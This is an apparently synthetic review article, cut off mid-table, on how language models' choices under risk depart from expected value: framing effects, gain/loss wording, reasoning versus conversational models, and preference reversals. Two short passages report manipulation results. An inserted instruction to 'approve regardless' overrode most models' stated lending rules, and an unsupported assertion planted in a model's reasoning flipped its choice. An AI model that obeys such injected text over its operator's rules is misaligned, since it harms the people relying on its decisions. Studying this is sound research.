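# When verbal plausibility and computed expected value disagree in language model decisions

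## Expected value, persuasive reasons and three kinds of disagreement

Decision theory studies how to choose between options when their results are uncertain. Its standard method is to list the possible outcomes of each option, assign each outcome a probability and a value, and combine these into a score. People seldom decide this way in ordinary life. They look for a good reason to choose an option, and they explain their choices to others with reasons rather than calculations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. They can do the calculation and also write a persuasive case, but the two sometimes support different options. A firm that asks a model which supplier to use may therefore get a persuasive recommendation that would lose it money on average.

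We can say this has happened only if we know what the calculation involves and what would count as evidence that a model ignored it. A hypothetical purchase illustrates both.

### Two suppliers and a payroll

Suppose a firm must pick one of two suppliers. Supplier A delivers with probability 0.95, and the firm then gains 1,000. Supplier B delivers with probability 0.60, and the firm then gains 2,000. If the delivery fails, the firm gains nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, so A is worth 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 and B is worth 0.60 × 2,000 = 1,200. A risk-neutral firm ranks options by expected value alone, with no extra weight on safety or on large prizes, so it picks B. These values are averages over many orders, and over a hundred orders B would bring in about 25,000 more than A.

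Suppose somebody objects that A is reliable. This is true and sounds decisive, but the 0.95 probability already accounts for it. Even if A were perfectly reliable, it would be worth only 1,000, which is still less than B. B's record could change the answer. The break-even probability for B, at which the two options have equal expected value, is 950 / 2,000 = 0.475. Choosing A therefore requires evidence that B delivers less than 47.5% of the time, and A's reliability is not evidence about B.

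The objection gets better if the firm has wages to pay on Friday and will miss payroll unless at least 500 comes in. Either delivery would cover it, so the chance of missing payroll is 0.05 with A and 0.40 with B. Say the owners consider a missed payroll as bad as losing a further 2,000. Expected utility is the same sum as before, with payoffs replaced by how much each outcome matters to the person deciding:

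- A: 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 850
- B: 0.60 × 2,000 − 0.40 × 2,000 = 400

A is now the right choice, as it is for any payroll cost above about 714. At a cost of 2,000, B's break-even probability, now defined as the point where the two options have equal expected utility, rises from 0.475 to about 0.71.

The same amount of money can matter more to one person than to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Bernoulli's example from 1738, in which a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000, though the ticket's expected value is 10,000 for both of them. A second example in the entry bears more directly on verbal arguments. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5,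 and walking dry and unburdened 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, leaving it is better, by 4.4 to 4. The walker ranks the outcomes in the same order both times, but the choice changes because the distances between the utilities do.

A verbal case usually ranks the outcomes but omits how much better or worse one is than another. "Missing payroll would be the worst outcome" is true whether the cost is 100 or 100,000, but the right supplier depends on which it is.

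### Where a good-sounding reason gets in

Choosing between A and B takes five steps: estimating the probabilities, valuing the outcomes, combining the two, choosing, and explaining the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that the theory keeps the first two steps separate by using one function for probabilities and another for utilities. A persuasive sentence can influence any of the five steps.

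A decider might lower its estimate for B from 0.60 to 0.45 because of a vivid story about one late shipment. That is below break-even, so the rest of the calculation correctly returns A, and only B's delivery records would expose the mistake. When valuing the outcomes, the decider might respond to talk of embarrassment by assigning a failed delivery a large cost that the owners would never confirm if asked for a figure. When combining the parts, it can count reliability twice, once in the 0.95 and again as a bonus. It can also calculate 950 and 1,200 correctly and still name A. Finally, the choice may have come from something trivial, such as the order of the options, with the reason added afterwards. An outsider who reads only "choose A, because it is reliable" cannot tell which of these occurred.

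Verbal descriptions can also leave out the information needed to calculate expected value. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) gives an example in which option A pays 1 for sure, while option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B always pays more. A language model described each option without figures. It described A as consistent and lacking surprisingly high rewards, and recommended B to risk-takers seeking a larger gain. Both descriptions are accurate, but a cautious reader who saw only them could reasonably choose A, the worse option.

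### How people choose by reasons

Psychologists studied how reasons influence people's decisions long before anyone looked for the same effect in language models. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) sets out the general view and reviews experiments that manipulate the reasons available to a decision-maker. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes people as treating a decision rather like a problem to solve and searching for a compelling argument for one option over another.

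An experiment by Tversky and Shafir isolates the effect of having a clear argument for one option. Half the participants were offered a 65% chance of $15 or a 30% chance of $35. The others were offered the same 65% chance of $15 or a 65% chance of $14. Everyone could pay $1 to add a third gamble, drawn at random from a list they had already read. When the alternative was the $14 gamble, the $15 one was clearly better, and 40% of people paid. When the alternative was the $35 gamble, each option had an advantage, and 64% paid. People who simply maximised value would not have paid more often in the second case, because the $15 gamble was available in both pairs, so their best option was at least as good.

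The reasons that come to mind also depend on the question. Shafir gave people a custody case with one bland parent and one parent who had striking merits and striking faults. Most people awarded custody to the striking parent, but when asked whom to deny custody, most denied it to the same parent. Chandrashekar and colleagues reran Shafir's eight choose-or-reject problems in 2021 and reproduced only two of the results. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that people no longer saw several of the attributes as good or bad in the way they had three decades earlier, and that updating the attributes restored the original findings. The effect seems real, but it depends more on wording than the early reports suggested.

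Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, had 86 people choose between lotteries in 20 problems, for real payment, and write a short account of each choice. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then checked each account against a list of 47 possible reasons. The reasons it found favoured the option the person had chosen in about 95% of cases. The most common reasons were avoiding a loss, preferring the better chance of a good outcome, securing the best minimum and taking a sure thing. Expected value came up much less often. People may rarely use it, or they may use something close to it but find it hard to put into words; the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The reasons varied far more between problems than between people, and people gave reasons favouring sure options more often when one was available.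 "A is reliable" is a reason of this kind, based on the chances of success and not the size of the prize.

Explanations written after a choice may be reconstructions, as Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge, but the evidence for people is fairly encouraging. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* pairs 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud with their risky choices, and the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found over five studies that participants were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, although some were much less accurate than others. These findings don't carry over to a language model's account of its own choice, which has to be tested separately.

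### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot directly observe the reason behind a choice, so they look for choices that a model should not make if it were following the computed expected values. They rely on three patterns, which differ considerably in what they prove.

In one pattern, called a framing effect, the choice changes with the wording alone. The best-known example is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that threatened 600 lives. In one group of 152, 72% chose a program that would save 200 people over a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would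 die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. In both wordings, each program has 200 expected survivors.

A switch like this shows that something other than probabilities and payoffs affected the answers. The answers are inconsistent, but that doesn't make either one bad. The programs have the same expected value, so switching between them doesn't change the average number of lives lost, and switching between two equal gambles wouldn't change the expected payoff.

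Researchers have since varied the wording for language models too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product, after a sentence of context meant to leave the product's usefulness unchanged. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Some cues, however, include information about the buyer. One practical cue mentions replacing an item without overpaying, so a model that then picks the cheaper version is arguably following the request. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account is a cleaner test, and it made the models only 36% more likely to pick the premium version.

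Not every switch of this kind involves persuasion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models were coherent about the economic content of investment portfolios, but often gave identical portfolios different weights when their labels or positions changed, even though neither is a reason to prefer a portfolio.

Sometimes the chosen option has the lower expected value. The decider gives up money on average but may accept that, as the payroll example shows. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 84% of 150 people took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, which is worth $250. Giving up $10 on average to avoid a gamble is ordinary risk aversion, and that choice alone doesn't show a mistake. The same people also chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% gambled. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance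 of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case, so no attitude to risk can justify the popular pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them took the better one.

Such clear-cut cases are uncommon, so the usual way to tell caution from error is to vary the payoffs and see whether the choices change accordingly. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a series of even-odds gambles against a sure amount. Five models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2) followed expected value closely, gambling at least 94% of the time when the gamble was worth more than the sure amount and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. When the two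 were equal, most models took the sure amount, a preference for safety that does not reduce expected value. Llama 4 Maverick gambled on 31.9% of trials when the gamble was worth more and on 22.8% when it was worth less. A cautious chooser would gamble more often than that once the payoffs were good, so this pattern looks more like a failure to take account of the payoffs than like caution.

The remaining pattern is a choice that contradicts figures the model stated. This is the knowing-doing gap, close to the subject of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026). If a model puts B's chance of delivery at 0.60 and then recommends A, the choice cannot be defended by saying that the model thought B was less likely to deliver than that. Risk aversion could still justify the choice, unless the model has also stated what it is trying to maximise, for example by giving expected values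 of 950 and 1,200 and saying that it should choose the option with the higher one. The contradiction shows that the statement and the choice did not come from one consistent set of figures, but the stated figures may still be wrong, and if B really delivers 40% of the time, A was the better choice.

None of these patterns measures verbal plausibility, meaning how convincing the stated case for an option sounds apart from its probabilities and payoffs. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) is a rare study that collects plausibility judgements. In it, arguments written by a language model for and against an answer to a question shifted how plausible people and models found that answer, but the questions involved no payoffs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* instead inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning asserting, without evidence, that its second-choice action was correct.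 In the 201 cases analysed, the model's preference always switched to that action if its probability of taking its eventual action had been below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. However, a bare assertion is not a good argument, and the experiment did not ask anyone how convincing the sentence was. Most studies of models neither collect plausibility judgements nor edit the model's reasoning. They observe that choices moved when the text around them changed, and a persuasive reason is only one possible explanation, along with option order, risk aversion and bad arithmetic.

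## Six models asked about the same choice as gains and as losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, adapted the 1981 disease problem, which words the same choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models had to answer directly, without working through the problem first.

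The researchers wrote four stories, about an outbreak threatening 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 pieces of city equipment and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, a safe option saves one third for certain and a risky option saves either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm stories, the gamble succeeds one time in three, so both options save 200 on average. In the other two, the chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 50%, so whether the gamble is better than the safe option depends on the figure one assumes. Neither choice is a mistake in any of the stories, so the experiment tests only whether a model is consistent.

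Each story had a gain wording and a loss wording, and each model answered each version 30 times. Every model chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The researchers call the difference between the two shares the wording gap. It ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording. Because the models replied with a single letter, the experiment shows that the wording changed their choices but does not show whether any argument did.

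### What happened when the models could read more

People facing a real decision can usually find out more before they choose. To imitate this, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote seven information cards for each story, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about each option. A model was given the names of the cards and could select at most two, three or four to read before choosing an option. The cards were the same under both wordings.

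The wording gap, in percentage points, changed as follows:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

After a first batch of 360 runs and before the other 11,160, the researchers decided that a gap under 10 points was too small to matter much in practice. A result passed only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and +10. Only two of the 18 results with cards passed: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but their intervals extended above +10. The 10-point threshold is a judgement, and no result would have passed with a threshold of 5 points.

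For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak story. Without it, their gaps were at most 3 points whenever they had cards. The models may have been responding to a familiar textbook problem or to the mention of deaths, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The two outbreak wordings may also not be exactly equivalent, because one states that 200 people are saved without mentioning the other 400, while the other states that 400 will die.

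Chandramouli and Gernand give two reasons to doubt that information makes most models less sensitive to wording. The first is that a model answered in one step without cards, but with cards it made a selection before answering, so the change in procedure could account for part of the drop between no cards and two. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem. Over that range the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models, but grew by 8 in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

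The second problem is that most cards gave reasons against the gamble. In the storm story, for example, they described the risk of cascading outages if the gamble failed. Only the benefits card gave a reason to take the risk, and the models mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. The models already chose the safe option almost every time under the gain wording, so reasons for caution had room to raise the share of safe choices only under the loss wording. The gap between the two wordings would then shrink even if the models stayed just as sensitive to wording.

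This cannot explain GPT-4o-mini, which gambled more under the loss wording as its card limit rose from two to four. It also opened the benefits card more often, in 41% of runs with a limit of two and 86% with a limit of four. But GPT-4.1 became more cautious even though it also opened that card more often, rising from 12% to 82% of runs, so the benefits card isn't a good explanation either.

The cards also showed the models both descriptions of the outcome, since the benefits card described what would be saved and the worst-case card described what would be lost. Separate evidence suggests that the description a model sees can greatly affect its advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, giving either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The recommendation,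 which could be yes, no or uncertain, changed in 32.4% of cases but flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain, when the model was given the chance of success, to no, when it was given the chance of failure.

When the researchers gave three of these models both probabilities, the share of answers that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when an identical prompt was repeated. Asking the models to identify the missing probability themselves lowered the share only to 22.8%. A user who knows that a treatment fails 40% of the time would therefore do well to add that it works 60% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

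Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the stories and cards to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose safety 69% of the time in the gain stories and 49% in the loss stories. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. This looks like the pattern in several of the models, but the comparison is weak. The students always saw the outbreak and fund stories first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire stories, worded as losses, so topic and order changed along with the wording. They also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later stories, perhaps because they were tired.

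### The same arithmetic in seven stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, varied the story much more widely. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each story offered a choice between a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all with an expected value of 0.5. Depending on the story, the points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game or control of territory. Payne wrote each story once about gaining points and once about preventing or reversing a loss.

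The share of answers that took the certain option, over all the models, was:

| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The models gambled more in the loss version of the sporting and military stories, hardly changed in the merger and trade stories, and became far more cautious in the career story. Payne concludes that the context of a decision matters more than whether its outcomes are gains or losses.

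The loss versions of his stories often change the facts as well as the wording, so they don't isolate the effect of wording as cleanly as the disease problem does. The championship game is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. A coach in a tied game with little time left has good reason to take a certain lead, however small. The loss version of the career story describes widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive. Some of the large differences in the table could therefore reflect sensible responses to different situations.

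One of GPT-4o's explanations is harder to defend. Its team was 15 points behind, and the most aggressive option offered a 25% chance of preventing 2 further points. GPT-4o repeated these figures correctly, then chose that option as the "only realistic chance to significantly impact the score" and said it could set off a comeback. Preventing 2 points cannot close a 15-point gap, so this familiar argument about desperate situations relies on a benefit that is not in the stated payoffs. This is only one example, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but it shows that a persuasive argument can conflict with figures in the same answer.

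Payne also checked how often the models calculated expected values. According to one model's coding of the explanations, they did so in 80% of answers to the career story but in only 20% to 32% of answers to the military ones. More frequent calculation was not reliably associated with smaller framing effects. In the maritime crisis, o3 correctly calculated that all three options had an expected value of 0.5, then chose to deploy forces in one run and to negotiate in another. Because the expected values were equal, o3 had to choose on some other basis, and the story provided many. Its choices therefore don't support Payne's view that such cases show language overriding mathematics.

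### What disappeared along with the story

In another experiment, Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in mathematical notation. The "loss" version now differed only in starting below zero instead of at zero. The framing effect disappeared. When the models could declare a tie, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one option, both took the certain one every time, whatever the starting point.

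The mathematical version removed the emotive language, but it also stated that value rises in direct proportion to points and asked for the action with the highest expected value. The stories never told the models what to maximise, and a coach or a head of state might reasonably care about something other than average points. The notation ruled this out. The effect could have disappeared because the emotive language was gone, because the models now had an explicit objective, or for both reasons. Payne tested neither the story with the objective added nor the notation without it, so the results can't separate these explanations.

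GPT-4o and o3 could calculate these expected values and identify them as equal, so their inconsistency in the stories did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

A third design omits probabilities. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a survival vote. Anyone who votes A survives, while anyone who votes B dies unless at least half of the voters choose B. One version describes the choice from the individual's side, beginning with A's guarantee of survival. In the other, the models are told that B voters die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second.

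Every family moved toward B. DeepSeek moved least, from 25% to 35%, but with only three models and 60 answers per version, this is weak evidence that it is a real exception. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

Switching votes between the two versions is not necessarily irrational, even though the rules are the same, because the value of voting B depends on how many others vote B, which a model has to guess. If the other voters read the same text, a version that says everyone can survive might persuade more of them to choose B, so the wording is evidence about how they will vote. Wang and Zhang did not ask the models how many others they expected to vote B, so we can't tell whether the wording changed those estimates, the models' concern for others, or neither.

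### A hardship story and a credit score

Chun and Elkins (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Paradox of Robustness*. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on decisions that follow stated rules. In one, a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant's score is 672. The researchers added either an emotional account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. They built 162 prompts this way from nine basic cases in lending, medical triage and grade appeals.

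The emotional accounts changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The models did respond to relevant facts. When the researchers changed one, such as by raising the credit score to 700, the models made the correct new decision 82.2% of the time overall, and at least 97% of the time in the lending and triage cases checked.

The original instructions told the models to ignore personal stories, which makes the result less surprising. Chun and Elkins therefore removed the rules against considering such stories and placed the applicant's statement among the facts of the case. The shift was still only 2.4 points, and its confidence interval included zero. They left the decision thresholds in place, though, so the models always had a rule that determined the decision.

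Three borderline cases are the most informative. In the first, an applicant barely met every lending requirement, with a credit score of exactly 680. The models approved all of these applications, with or without the hardship story. In the second, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether that met the rule's requirement of "substantial progress". Here the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, by 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 50 for Llama-3-8B. This fits the idea that stories matter where a rule leaves room for judgement, but it is far from conclusive, because the interval for the average ran from −1.5 to +17.9 and this average effect was the largest of many comparisons. The third case, a patient with borderline vital signs and intermittent confusion, also called for judgement, but the story made almost no difference.

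These findings are compatible with the large framing effects because the tasks differ in several ways. Chun and Elkins added an irrelevant story to a case with a correct answer, while Chandramouli and Gernand redescribed the outcomes themselves in a choice where neither option was better. An explicit rule may well explain the difference. Payne's mathematical version also supplied a rule, and its results fit this explanation. But none of these researchers worded the same choice as gains and as losses and compared the answers with and without a rule. A direct test could add a line to the disease problem telling the model to maximise expected survivors and to take the certain option in a tie.

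A rule also protects against only some kinds of text. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, of the eight models, resisted the instruction.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models seem much less sensitive to wording in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They looked for the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two, then repeated the test with 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer.

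For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the point of indifference moved by less than a hundredth of a token. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by about 0.9 tokens, and by nearly 1 when the order of the options changed. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the reverse. These ranges leave out the 20% of rewordings that varied most, so they understate the largest effects. The rewordings Mikaelson and colleagues describe also change how the chance is expressed, for instance as "5 in 10 times", but they do not turn gains into losses.

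Tests of gains against losses on more recent models have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that recommendations changed with the wording in 33.4% of cases for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Marks and Vollberg found that their nine models weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with about twice as much for people. That study used gambles with actual losses, though, rather than one outcome described in two ways.

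A test of a decision model called Jev suggests that counting choices can miss part of the effect of wording. In one version of the problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers, under both wordings, but the probability it assigned to the risky option fell by an average of 10.7 points when the outcomes were described as losses.

Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to their greater use of expected value. This should help whenever the options differ in expected value. In the disease problem, the two programs have the same expected value, so even a model that always maximises it must choose between them some other way, and its answers could still depend on the wording.

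## Twenty models choosing between gambles, and four models pricing them

Most choices are not exact ties like the disease problem, so it matters more whether a model takes the better option when there is one. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested this by giving 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
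|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the chooser would lose these amounts instead of winning them. The researchers varied the order of the two options and whether the model had to explain its choice. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past results for each option and left the model to work out the odds. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

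Ge and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's answers and those of an imaginary risk-neutral chooser. A model scores 1 if its choices change from question to question exactly as the imaginary chooser's do, and 0 if there is no relation. This score differs from the share of correct answers, because a model that always picked the first option would be right half the time but score 0.

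The best-known models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.5. Ge and colleagues call these conversational models because they are tuned for dialogue and normally answer without long working. People scored 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

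The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a persuasive reason caused the model to choose badly.

The conversational models also did badly on a measure of consistency between gains and losses, but this measure is hard to interpret. The disease problem describes one outcome in two ways, whereas losing 3,500 is a different outcome from winning it. The measure treats choices as consistent if they reverse when gains become losses, as they would for someone who follows expected value. A cautious person might prefer a certain gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of winning 5,000, and also prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. That person would be scored as completely inconsistent for choosing the certain option both times.

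Replacing the stated odds with lists of past results made every model follow expected value less closely. The change was modest for the well-known reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. The well-known conversational models did better with 100 results than with 20, so the length of the list probably didn't cause the decline. People, by contrast, followed expected value more closely when they saw past results.

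### What separates the two groups

Companies rarely disclose how they train their models, so comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 cannot show which part of the training matters. Ge and colleagues therefore also compared models whose weights anyone can download. In each of three families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, they tested a conversational version and a version of the same size trained for reasoning.

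They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. One number in it measures decisiveness, or how strongly a difference in value between the options determines the choice. Near 0, the model is in effect tossing a coin. At 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, it almost always takes the option that the formula values more. With stated odds, the results for losses were:

| Family | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
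|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 121 | 1,000 |

Decisiveness for gains also rose in all three families. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

The history of the Olmo models complicates this conclusion. Olmo's reasoning version was trained in several stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers. After this stage, its choices with stated odds were already almost the same as the finished model's. The conversational version started as a copy of the model at that point and then received different training, so it had already been trained to reason, yet it ended up in the other group. Perhaps a model's group depends on whether it works through the problem before it answers, not on whether it has ever learned the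 mathematics. The researchers did not test this, which would require running the same model with and without its working.

The division is less clear in newer models. Mikaelson and colleagues tested successive OpenAI models with extended reasoning switched off, although some prompts asked the models to show their working in the answer. For a 50% chance of 20 tokens, the point of indifference was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token, a risk-neutral chooser would score 9.49 rather than the gamble's expected value of 10. A model released in 2026 may therefore follow expected value in a simple gamble even without a separate reasoning mode.

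### Explanations that come after the answer

Ge and colleagues asked models for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. For most models, giving one sentence brought choices closer to expected value than giving no explanation did, but giving a mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

Exceptions included Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly changed. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack the training to use a mathematical explanation, so asking for one only produces more text.

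Another possible reason is the order of the request, which was to answer A or B "plus a brief mathematical explanation". A model that follows this order writes the letter first, and because language models produce text from left to right, the calculation comes too late to affect it. This doesn't explain why one sentence helped, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it. Mikaelson and colleagues did ask for the reasoning first, and the earlier OpenAI models then came closer to risk neutrality than when they gave only an answer. Someone who wants a calculation to influence a recommendation should therefore ask for the calculation first.

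### How far three pairs can be trusted

The difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck. It persisted when Ge and colleagues changed the opening words of the prompt and when they simulated the random variation in the answers. But they used only three pairs of gambles, and repeating the same questions cannot show how the models would choose between others. Six of the 20 models are also intermediate stages in the training of Olmo models, so there are fewer than 20 separate models.

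The correlation also doesn't account for how much expected value a wrong choice gives up. In the gain versions, choosing the worse option gives up about 1% in the first pair and 12.5% in the other two. Choosing a 34% chance of 96 over a 33% chance of 100, the mistake in the first pair, lowers the score as much as a mistake that gives up more.

Marks and Vollberg's experiment with other gambles supports part of the finding. GPT-5.2 followed expected value closely, but GPT-4o-mini, an older conversational model, took the gamble 82.9% of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount and 53.6% of the time when it was worth less. It gambled far too often, so its errors do not seem to come from caution.

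But larger sums can change the behaviour of models that follow expected value in small gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount rose from about 10% to 24%. Ge and colleagues' largest prize was 5,000, so their scores provide little evidence about decisions involving millions.

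### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

People can also express a preference by naming a price. Someone who prefers one gamble to another should ask at least as much money for it as for the other. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often break this rule. They offered one gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, and far fewer did the opposite. Caution cannot explain this, because a cautious person would put the higher price on the safer gamble.

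A preregistered experiment in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. Each model chose between the two gambles in one session and set a selling price for each one in two separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers. Each question ran ten times at each of the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. The experiment presented the gambles in three ways and included eight extra pairs as a check, for a total of 25,920 calls.

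Because the answers came from separate sessions, the experiment estimated how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with randomly drawn prices. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time. It prices the safer gamble higher in 30% of comparisons and the riskier one higher in 60%, and the prices are tied in the other 10%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 35% for the safer gamble and 65% for the riskier one. The two kinds of disagreement are then:

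- choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher: 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52
- choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher: 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07

The inconsistency rate is the sum, 59%. Some of this could come from pairing answers at random, so the experiment also included a lower bound, the least disagreement that the percentages allow. If 80% of choices favour the safer gamble but only 35% of price comparisons do, at least 45% of the pairs (80 − 35) must disagree, however the answers are paired.

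When the prompt gave probabilities as decimals, which was the main version, the averages over the four models were:

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
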